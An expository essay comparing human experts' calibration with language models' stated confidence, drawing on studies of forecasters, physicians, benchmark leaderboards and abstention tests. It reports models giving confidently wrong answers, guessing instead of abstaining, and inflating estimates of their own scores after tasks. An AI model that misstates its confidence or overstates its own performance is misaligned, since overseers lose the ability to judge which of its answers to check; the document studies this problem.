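Everyone in this experiment stated the same confidence, 90%, so experts could not be more confident than novices when they were wrong. But experts who missed the true value had usually given a narrower range than novices who missed it, at least on the percentage questions. Whether that makes the error more dangerous depends on how the listener uses the estimate. McKenzie and colleagues imagine two estimates of a house price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sold for $525,000, the narrow estimate would have missed, but many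 buyers would still have found it more useful. They also describe an American manufacturer that planned the capacity of a new factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet the demand.

Listeners seem to overestimate how often experts are right when they say they are confident. McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to another 136 students and asked how often each group's "90% sure" ranges would contain the truth. The students guessed 48% for novices, which was close, and 75% for experts, when the real figure was 44%. They correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges with better midpoints, but someone deciding whether to check an expert's work needs to know how often those ranges contain the truth.

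One limitation is that these experts knew a lot about their subject but did not regularly make such estimates. Results vary among people whose work is closer to the task. McKenzie and colleagues cite currency experts whose 90% ranges for exchange rates did no better than those of well-informed novices, with hit rates between 40% and 56%. They also cite postgraduate finance students who were more overconfident about share prices than undergraduates. Professional auditors did far better when estimating account balances, with 93% of the true values falling within their 98% ranges, but the experimenters had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers.

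### Physicians' confidence in their diagnoses

In an experiment by Meyer and colleagues (2013), physicians diagnosed a mixture of easier and more difficult cases. Enterprising Investor's *What Do Experts Really Know?* (2024) reports that their confidence stayed around 70% even on the difficult cases, where only 5.8% of their diagnoses were correct. A patient with a difficult case would have had little hint from the physician's manner that the diagnosis was probably wrong.

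The experiment did not compare physicians with laypeople, so it cannot show that expertise made anyone more confident. A set of cases on which 94% of attempts fail is also much harder than a physician's usual work. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that physicians' confidence can change very little with the difficulty of the case.

*Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a national survey of anaesthesiology residents, is more encouraging. The answers residents marked as confident were right 90.8% of the time, and the rest were right 63.3% of the time. Overall, the residents got 80.9% of 13 items right and marked 64.2% of their answers as confident. The researchers call this underconfidence, which is a rather loose use of the term, since someone who marks an answer as confident only when nearly certain will always seem underconfident by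 that measure.

These figures imply that the residents marked as confident about 160 of the roughly 510 answers they did not get right, or 31%, compared with 72% of their right answers. A supervisor who checked only the unmarked answers would have skipped most of the correct answers but missed nearly a third of the mistakes. Half the residents made at least one confident error. This is about what one would expect even if nobody was especially reckless, because each resident answered 13 items and made such an error on an average of 5.9% of them.

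### Weather forecasters and political experts

*How Well Do COP22 Attendees Understand Graphs on Climate Change Health Impacts* notes that experts' calibration varies widely between professions. Earlier studies found that meteorologists and bridge players were well calibrated, while physicians and lawyers were poorly calibrated.

Weather forecasters have been the standard example of good calibration for half a century. In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, argued that every forecast should come with a number showing how much to trust it. In 1976, Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, while most other people overestimated how much they knew. They guessed that the forecasters were well calibrated because they had given probabilities every day for years, and called for more research on how much practice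 people need and what kind of feedback works best.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) summarises Philip Tetlock's long-term survey of political experts, published in 2005. The experts were persistently overconfident, and people forecasting outside their own field were no less accurate than those who claimed expertise. The experts had no particular incentive to be accurate and no training in using probabilities, and they seldom got prompt, clear feedback on whether they had been right.

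In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that signs the expert can observe reliably predict what happens next. The expert also needs long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback to learn those patterns. If either condition fails, experts can feel just as confident without having the skill, so Kahneman and Klein warned against treating confidence as evidence that a judgment is sound.

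Weather forecasting meets both conditions fairly well. Similar weather patterns recur, and a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. A political expert who predicts that a government will fall within ten years may never see a comparable situation again, and may well have forgotten the prediction by the time anyone can check it.

Moore and colleagues studied a competition in which political forecasters worked under conditions closer to a meteorologist's. An American intelligence research agency set 344 questions over three years, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. The questions had clear criteria and usually resolved in less than a year, and forecasters could see their scores change as questions closed. The 2,860 people in the study made nearly half a million forecasts. On average,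 they were 65.4% sure they had picked the right outcome, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

That is a much smaller gap than psychologists usually find in the laboratory. Moore and colleagues liken these forecasters to the meteorologists Murphy and Winkler studied in 1977. The meteorologists had an average Brier score of 0.13 for next-day rain forecasts, and the political forecasters scored 0.14 in the final week of each question. This comparison is somewhat generous to the political forecasters, because a political question may be nearly settled by its final week. They were also volunteers answering different questions from Tetlock's experts, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to better feedback.

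Even these forecasters were sometimes certain and wrong. They claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, so about one forecast in 80 was both completely certain and wrong. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true more often, 90% of the time. The certain forecasts were least reliable when people made them soon after a question opened, with little information to justify them.

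An hour of online training before the forecasting began cut overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0 among people who worked alone, and the benefit lasted through the year. Teams with the same training were overconfident by 0.7 points. Calibration improved during each year's competition, but people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first. Feedback may help mostly early on, or people may need somebody to tell them what to look for in it.

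The forecasters' ratings of their own expertise on a question had little to do with their accuracy or calibration. More generally, Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people's claims to expertise correlate only modestly with their later performance. A forecaster's record is therefore a better guide to whom to trust than the forecaster's own claim to expertise.

### Learning how often one is wrong

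Findings on expert overconfidence differ partly because researchers define "expert" differently. According to *Are experts overconfident?*, people who are experts by experience or job title typically overestimate how often their judgments are right. For people who qualify by doing well on tests of knowledge, the results are mixed. When asked for a range that should contain the true answer, experts by any definition give ranges that are too narrow, but so does nearly everyone else. A capable language model resembles the experts who qualify by test results, the group for which the human evidence is least settled.

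Experts reliably get more answers right, and they seem to make fewer false claims of knowledge. There is little evidence that learning a subject makes people less sure of the answers they still get wrong, and Han and Dunning give some reason to think it can make them surer. Whether experts' stated confidence is useful to a listener depends much more on the task and on what the experts have learned about their own errors than on their knowledge of the subject. People can learn about their own errors without learning more about the subject.

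Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, tested eight experts in calibration. They were psychologists who studied confidence judgments, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, and research assistants who had read the literature. The experts answered 500 two-option questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more inhabitants. Twelve untrained people answered the same questions, as did fifteen people who had previously answered between 600 and 2,200 practice questions and received feedback on their calibration after every 200. The last row of the table follows from the other rows.

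| | Untrained | Trained | Calibration experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Share of wrong answers given with 100% confidence | 11% | 1% | 1% |

The untrained people were completely certain of about one in nine of their wrong answers, compared with about one in ninety for the trained people. Better knowledge of cities and dates cannot explain the difference, because the trained people got slightly fewer questions right. They had presumably learned from the feedback that their feeling of certainty was less reliable than it seemed.

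The groups were small, and everyone in the trained and expert groups knew that calibration was the point of the exercise. The improvement also had a drawback, because the calibration experts gave only about 37 right answers each with full confidence, compared with about 95 for the untrained people, even though the experts got more questions right. Someone checking every answer given with less than full confidence would have spent far more time on the experts' correct answers than on the untrained people's. Overall the experts were underconfident by 6.8 points, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that they had been so determined to avoid overconfidence that they overcorrected.

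In a 1977 study of the hard-easy effect, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were overconfident when they got fewer than about 80% of questions right and underconfident when they got more. That study counted a question as easy if most participants got it right, which exaggerates the effect. In 1980 they sorted the questions in advance, by how far apart the two populations, distances or dates were, and the effect remained. They estimated that the untrained group's average confidence would match its accuracy on a test where it got 78% right. The figure was 63% for the trained group and 58% for the calibration experts. The trained group might therefore have looked best calibrated partly because the test's difficulty happened to suit them.

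The researchers also divided each group's rise in confidence from the hard questions to the easy ones by its rise in accuracy. Someone who judged difficulty perfectly would score 1. The untrained people averaged 0.37, the calibration experts 0.60 and the trained people 0.30. Practice with feedback made people much less likely to be certain of a wrong answer, mainly by making them more cautious in general, but it did not make them better at noticing which questions were hard.

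## What language models say about their confidence when they are wrong

Researchers can compare language models more closely than they can compare experts with nonexperts, because they can ask a weak model and a strong one the same thousands of questions and request a percentage for confidence in every answer. Some strong models are far more confident in their mistakes than weaker models are, while others are far less confident.

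### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest public collection of figures is the Scale Labs leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, which gives accuracy and calibration error on the exam's 2,500 questions for more than fifty models. The lowest scorer, which the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 2.7% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89 points. The leader got 54.8% right and had an error of 39 points. The better model's confidence seems to be much closer to its actual accuracy.

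That difference could come entirely from accuracy, though. A model that stated 93% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of about 90 if it got 2.7% right, and about 38 if it got 54.8% right. Those are almost exactly the figures for GPT-4o and the leader, yet the model would state 93% confidence in its wrong answers in both cases.

The real models may not have behaved like that. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error, so the average was at most about 92% for GPT-4o and 94% for the leader. The bin that the software leaves out raises these limits by two to four points. If the leader's average was close to its limit, the model was at least 86% confident when wrong, but if the average was well below the limit, the model may have been much less confident in its errors.

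Another model on the leaderboard got 46.5% right with a calibration error of 20 points, so its average confidence was at most about 67%, or 70% after allowing for the software. Its confidence when wrong was also no higher than 70%, unless it was more confident when wrong than when right. GPT-4o's confidence when wrong must have been higher, at 75% or more. Its root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy was 89 points, and since no gap can exceed 100 points, its average gap was at least 0.89², or 79 points. GPT-4o got almost everything wrong, so it could only have gaps that large by being overconfident.

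At least one much stronger model was less confident in its errors. Capability alone doesn't explain this, because the next model on the leaderboard got 46.4% right and had an error of 51.

The table below uses Scale Labs figures from February 2026 for several well-known models. The sum in the last column is an upper limit on a model's average confidence. It is also a reasonable first guess at that average, because it came within three points of the true value for the four OpenAI models whose average confidence Han and colleagues published.

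| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 | 84 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 5.7% | 83 | 89 |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3% | 79 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 24.4% | 67 | 91 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 31.6% | 49 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 34.4% | 46 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 45.9% | 50 | 96 |

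Calibration error falls steeply as accuracy rises, but the sum of the two shows no trend. If Gemini's average confidence was about 96%, it was at least 92% confident when wrong, which is as high as any figure in the table. The guess about average confidence is less reliable for Gemini than for the weak models, because none of the four OpenAI models got much more than 20% right.

The top models on the Scale Labs leaderboard show a similar pattern over time. In August 2025 the leader had an accuracy of 25.3% and an error of 50 points. Since then, the best accuracy has more than doubled and the leader's error has fallen by 11 points, but the upper limit on the leader's average confidence has risen from 75% to 94%.

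The exam probably exaggerates how confident models are in their errors, both because its questions had to defeat earlier models and because some of its official answers may be wrong. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's team partly replicated the finding. When the official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one is counted as confidently wrong. This distorts the figures most for strong models, because they make fewer real errors.

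### OpenAI's o1 and o3

Han and colleagues' 2025 comparison includes average confidence, so we can estimate confidence when wrong within a fairly narrow range. The upper end of that range assumes that the model was no more confident when wrong than when right.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 92–93% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 95–96% |
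| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 72–77% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 44–55% |

The small o3-mini answered more questions correctly than o1 but was slightly more confident when wrong. Confidence when wrong was at least 37 points lower for o3 than for o1. That drop would be enough to refute the argument about capable models if the argument required confidence in errors never to fall.

However, the lower confidence was of little use for deciding which answers to check. About one in five of o3's answers was right whether its stated confidence was high or low, so answers given at 90% were overconfident by about 70 points and those given at 10% were underconfident by about 10. Random confidence scores had nearly the same calibration error because they would have produced nearly the same pattern.

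o3 spread its stated confidence almost evenly over the scale, so roughly a fifth of its wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. The share was far higher for o1, which stated high confidence on most questions. An overseer using o3 would have seen fewer confident errors, but also many correct answers with low stated confidence.

Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked. o3's confidence averaged 84% on GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems on which it was underconfident. When Han and colleagues asked it to explain its confidence score, it gave no explanation, but its average confidence rose to 90% while its accuracy hardly changed. On the same problems, o1 and o3-mini tended to state 100% confidence every time, presumably even on the roughly 4% they got wrong. Some of those apparent errors may have been mistakes in the answer key.

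### Eleven models on the same questions

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan, Bien and Moore tested 11 models, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The results for individual tests are more useful here because they compare different models on the same questions.

BoolQ consists of true-or-false trivia questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the study, got 69% right and averaged 86% confidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 85% right and averaged 99% confidence, so it must have averaged at least 96% when it was wrong, probably ten or more points higher than Llama when Llama was wrong. OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 86%, but averaged only 83% confidence. If o3 was no more confident when wrong than when right, it was at least 13 points less confident in its errors than Gemini, though the two were almost equally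 accurate.

Confidence rose most sharply on logic questions from the American law school entrance test. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, got 35% of 86 questions right and averaged 64% confidence. DeepSeek-R1, the same company's reasoning model, got 95% right and averaged almost 100%. V3 made 56 errors, probably at an average confidence of 64% or less, while R1 made four at an average of at least 94%. Most overseers would prefer R1's four errors, but they would have had almost no warning of them from its stated confidence. Four errors are a tiny sample, and those questions may have had unusually tempting wrong answers.

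Another test avoids the selection problem by showing every model the same 1,790 answers. The researchers told each model that the answers were its own and asked how likely each one was to be right. About 52% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 60% confidence. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 96%, so its confidence in the wrong answers must have averaged at least 91%.

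Since both models judged the same mistakes, the newer one, Sonnet 4, really was more confident in them. But the prompt also told the models that they had answered as well as they could, and Sonnet 4 may have given more weight to that. On each of the other five tests, Sonnet 4 was slightly less confident on average than Sonnet 3.7. Results from the same two models can therefore support either side, depending on the test.

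The best evidence that capability helps comes from the test on life expectancy. Among the five reasoning models, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability of being right, compared with 0.48 for the six chat models. Some of that advantage may come from memorized figures, which would let a model give an accurate probability without judging its own uncertainty. An automated check found strong signs of specific figures from the public life tables behind the test in about 71% of the responses from both Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

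These tests asked for confidence in single answers, but Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment by Cash and colleagues in which people and four chatbots estimated their total scores before and after a task. The tasks included answering trivia questions, predicting American football results and guessing what a drawing showed. People and chatbots were both overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people brought their estimates closer to their real scores, while the chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident.

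Google's Gemini was the most overconfident. It predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.4. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did. These results show that the worst performer on a task can still be extremely confident about it, but they are weak evidence about current models because the researchers collected the data over two years with successive versions of the chatbots.

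### The audit of six flagship models

Sánchez's test with the folder of fund documents is more recent and resembles work that people actually supervise. Sánchez reports the overall share of confident errors and the accuracy within bands of confidence. Readers can use the accuracy in each band to count each model's confident errors among its wrong answers that came with a numerical confidence, both with the full folder and with only the relevant files.

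| Model | Accuracy, full folder | Errors at 80 or above, relevant files only | Errors at 80 or above, full folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 78.9% | 21 of 21 | 24 of 26 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 77.9% | 12 of 13 | 18 of 23 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 80.5% | 9 of 13 | 16 of 23 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 74.0% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 67.5% | 18 of 18 | 22 of 31 |
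| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 74.0% | 19 of 20 | 25 of 32 |
| All six | | 92 of 101 | 120 of 167 |

With the full folder, the share of errors made with confidence of 80 or above ranged from 47% for Alibaba's model to 92% for OpenAI's. The differences in accuracy are too small to explain this range. Almost all the accuracy gaps between pairs of models are within sampling error, and the test included only one model from each company, so it cannot show whether confidence in errors rises with capability.

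Comparing the two conditions is more informative because they use the same models and questions. Adding irrelevant files made the task harder and increased the number of errors, but the share of errors made with stated confidence of 80 or above fell from 91% to 72%. Errors on the easier version were therefore rarer but more confident, as we would expect if the argument about capable models is right, since a task also becomes easier when the model gets better.

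The disputed grader could account for some of this. A model had good reason to be confident in the correct answers that the grader marked wrong. Those answers would make up a larger share of the supposed errors in the easier condition, where there were fewer real errors.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Sánchez later judged two of the 41 questions defective, and running each question three times doesn't give three independent results. In 55% of Fable 5's runs with the full folder, the test also cut off the search and made the model answer. This happened in 20% of GPT-5.6-sol's runs and almost none of the other models' runs, so the models weren't stating their confidence under the same conditions.

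Sánchez also gave most of these models a short quiz on reading charts. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol both got 97.1% right, but Fable 5 averaged 89% confidence and GPT-5.6-sol 98%. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the lowest score, 84.3%, but its average confidence was also 98%, so it must have averaged at least 86% confidence on the questions it got wrong.

### Small models

Weak models can also be very confident when they are wrong, so high confidence in a wrong answer is not a reliable sign of capability. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the language model that Apple lets developers build into their apps, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. On factual questions its average confidence was 98.8%. About 68% of all its answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of at least 80.

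The confidence stated by Apple's small model did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 47% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. Three other small models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, scored between 47% and 52%. Apple's model did worst on questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. It gave a confident answer to 69% of these, while the others did so for 7% to 26%.

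Pandey and colleagues then looked for other warning signs by comparing confident right answers with confident wrong ones on 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability and hedging words. A program trained on those features ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time. Asking the same question several times and declining to answer when the replies disagreed worked much better, though it takes more computation. Confident answers to false-premise questions fell from 75% to 3%, and accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose from 43% to 83%.

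Other small models behave much like Apple's. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that were trained to follow instructions state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct.

If a weaker model, like Apple's, is already 99% confident in its mistakes, a stronger model can't be noticeably more confident in its own. The argument that confidence in mistakes rises with capability can therefore hold only where the weaker model shows some doubt, as DeepSeek-V3 did on the logic questions.

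Models may be overconfident partly because they are judging their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in answers they gave with their confidence in answers the user gave. The models were consistently more confident in their own. For one group of wrong answers, their confidence was near zero when the answer came from the user but up to 60% when it was their own. Otherwise, their confidence in their own answers was much the same whether the answers were right or wrong. An overseer might get a more accurate confidence estimate by presenting the model's answer as somebody else's.

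### Forecasts of fast-growing quantities

Stronger models can also be worse at expressing uncertainty about quantities. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked about 30 models to forecast how a series of numbers would continue. Each forecast consisted of five percentiles. The 90th percentile, for example, is a value that the model thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. The researchers ranked the models with an index that combines many standard tests, and scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score:

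score = ∫ (F(z) − I(z))² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and I(z) is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. The score is in effect the Brier score for "will the outcome be at most z?", added up over every possible z. Lower scores are better. A forecast whose upper percentiles lie far above the outcome scores badly because it is wrong over a wide range of possible values.

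One experiment used 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. The models saw 60 steps of growth, as unlabelled numbers, and had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and forecast quality. When the series grew in a straight line before a similar drop, more capable models made better forecasts, with a correlation of +0.61. The problem therefore depended on accelerating growth before the drop, not just on the drop itself.

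Real data gave similar results. The correlation was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases, −0.67 for American house prices before the crash of the 2000s and −0.59 for periods of hyperinflation. The researchers chose these cases because the trend later broke, so the results don't show how often a user would run into the problem.

Measles is a fairer test, because the researchers used all 35 seasons from 1928 to 1962, mild or severe. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). For influenza, which grows less explosively, there was no clear relation between capability and forecast accuracy.

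The scoring method also matters. Merrill and colleagues had models forecast events in a simulated strategy game. For quantities that often declined, such as a player's treasury or territory, the correlation between model strength and forecasting performance was −0.50 at the longest range. When the researchers converted the same forecasts into probabilities for yes-or-no questions, the correlation was +0.50. Anyone using only yes-or-no questions would have concluded that the stronger models were simply better forecasters.

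A comparison within one model family suggests that both size and later training contribute to the error. Merrill and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On the epidemic series, that training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

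This is weaker support for the argument about confident errors than it appears. As capability rose, the 90th percentile moved up and the 10th stayed roughly where it was, so the stronger models' ranges were wider. Someone who judged certainty by the width of the range would have thought the stronger models less sure. The stronger models assigned too much probability to continued growth. In the measles data, the higher percentiles fitted the worst seasons better, but most seasons were mild, so the models lost more than they gained.

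Knowing about the danger did not always help. When models were told which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting, the more capable ones again did better than the weaker ones. Identifying the hyperinflation data for them made no difference, although they recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. An overseer reading Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning about Brazilian prices in the late 1980s would have seen a correct warning that a currency reform could stabilise them, but the model followed the trend anyway, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

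### How much depends on the task

Claude Opus 4.6's average confidence in its wrong answers differed by at least 25 percentage points between two of these studies. In the benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, it got 76% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.103. Each wrong answer adds its squared confidence to that score, so the model's average confidence when wrong was at most √(0.103 / 0.24), or 66%. In *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026), which covers work such as extracting financial data and reasoning in several languages, its wrong answers had an average confidence above 91%, as did those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

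The mixture of questions probably explains much of this. A quarter of the questions in the benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues were ones a model could only guess at, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models usually stated 25% confidence on these, the chance of picking the right one of four options at random, and were right more often than that. Strong models can lower their confidence when a question makes it obvious that they don't know the answer.

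Models' stated confidence is a much worse guide to their errors when a wrong answer looks like a normal one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging a writer's age. Several treated a passage's style as evidence of its author's age, and the models that made this mistake most severely gave confidences between 73% and 88%. For the Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok models, higher confidence went with a lower chance of being right. An overseer who checked only these models' least confident answers would have caught fewer errors than one who picked answers at random.

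Language models also make confident errors in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that leading models produced false or unsupported content in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks while still expressing high confidence. It adds that such errors are more common for rare conditions, where a doctor would most want help.

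Models' confidence when wrong therefore doesn't consistently rise or fall with capability. When a strong model has nearly mastered a task, it tends to express very high confidence in its few remaining errors, as DeepSeek-R1 did on the logic questions. On questions far beyond the models' abilities, some newer models have become much less confident, while others have barely changed. The premise that stronger models are at least as confident in their errors as weaker ones holds for many pairs of models but not all, and the developer seems to matter at least as much as capability.

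An overseer would need calibration figures for the particular model and kind of work, and those are often missing. Hu and colleagues want benchmark developers to report calibration routinely. Scale Labs does so for most models, but it ranks them by accuracy. It lists a score of 46.1% for Sonnet 5.5, one of the newest models, but does not report its calibration error.

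## Why models give confident answers instead of declining

A model that is likely to be wrong can abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Abstaining gives overseers a very clear warning, but many models guess instead. This has little to do with how capable the models are and much more to do with how developers train and test them.

### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures guessing. A program wrote its 6,000 short factual questions from authoritative sources on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without searching the web. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

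Another model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of 25 is partly correct, 28 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The two main measures are:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

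hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model that abstained every time would score zero. That would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test, because only three gave more right answers than wrong ones.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have abstained. It is easy to confuse with the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The table shows how the two differ for four models from the original test. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, and the last one leaves out partly correct answers.

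| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (OpenAI) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, and GPT-5 had one of the highest. But when Haiku did answer, its answers were wrong about as often as GPT-5's. An overseer using Haiku would have seen fewer wrong answers only because Haiku answered far fewer questions.

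In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, though the models had not got worse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first, with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and had a hallucination rate between 51% and 63%, depending on rounding. The lowest hallucination rates were 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, and 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model whose name suggests it has 1.7 billion parameters.

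### What the spread shows about capability

Capability alone does not seem to determine how often models guess. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 17 points apart. Claude 4.1 Opus was only slightly less accurate than GPT-5, and its rate was 33 points lower. High scores on a general index of model ability did not reliably go with low hallucination rates either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, already an old model by then, had one of the lowest rates, at 51%.

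Something other than capability must therefore matter a great deal, but capability could still have some effect. Anthropic's models appear to guess more as they improve. The small Haiku had a rate of 26%, the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus had 48%, and the much stronger Fable 5.2 is above 50% on the newer questions.

The formula can produce the same pattern without any change in behaviour. Suppose a weak model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong because it learned something false, and abstains on the remaining 60. Its hallucination rate is 10/70, or 14%. A stronger model answers 80 correctly, makes the same 10 mistakes and abstains on the remaining 10, so its rate is 10/20, or 50%. The stronger model's rate is higher only because it abstains on fewer questions. Fable 5.2 gets fewer questions wrong than Haiku did, even though the easiest questions are gone.

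Stated confidence also differs between companies, and the differences have little to do with accuracy. In the test on guessing a writer's age, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports that average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across six models and several versions of the task. Stated confidence was a much better predictor of which model had produced an answer than of whether the answer was right. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% and rarely gave a figure far from that. Anthropic's Fable 5 tended to be right more often when it was more confident, but the correlation was only 0.12.

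### How abstention has changed since 2020

As older models grew larger, they gave more wrong answers in place of non-answers. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released from 2020 to 2023 from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. The tasks were sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and rearranging text, with 15 wordings for each kind of task. Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, got more answers right, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers much more often.

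The larger models did not become dependable on easy tasks either. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail when a user types "Add 3913 and 92", even though they succeed with "3913 + 92 =". Someone who had watched such a model add 50-digit numbers would have had little reason to check its answer to the easier sum.

Zhou and colleagues counted every reply that did not answer the question as avoidance, including rambling text. A model that has only learned to continue text produces many such replies, so the early models' avoidance should not be read as caution. Part of what they measured was instruction training getting models to answer questions at all.

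Since then, developers have produced models that abstain on purpose. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer mistakes, but its accuracy is slightly lower. On AA-Omniscience, the lowest hallucination rate was 26% in November 2025. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 17% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. The lowest rate is now 4%, although the change of questions may account for some of the latest drop.

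Some developers now choose to build capable models that abstain, so the trend that Zhou and colleagues found is not inevitable.

Declining to answer whole questions does not prevent every confident error. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In such cases the chatbot should have answered, but with a caveat.

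### Why tests reward guessing

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining produces false statements even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that hasn't seen the date enough times can only guess. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once matters because it indicates how many others never appeared at all.

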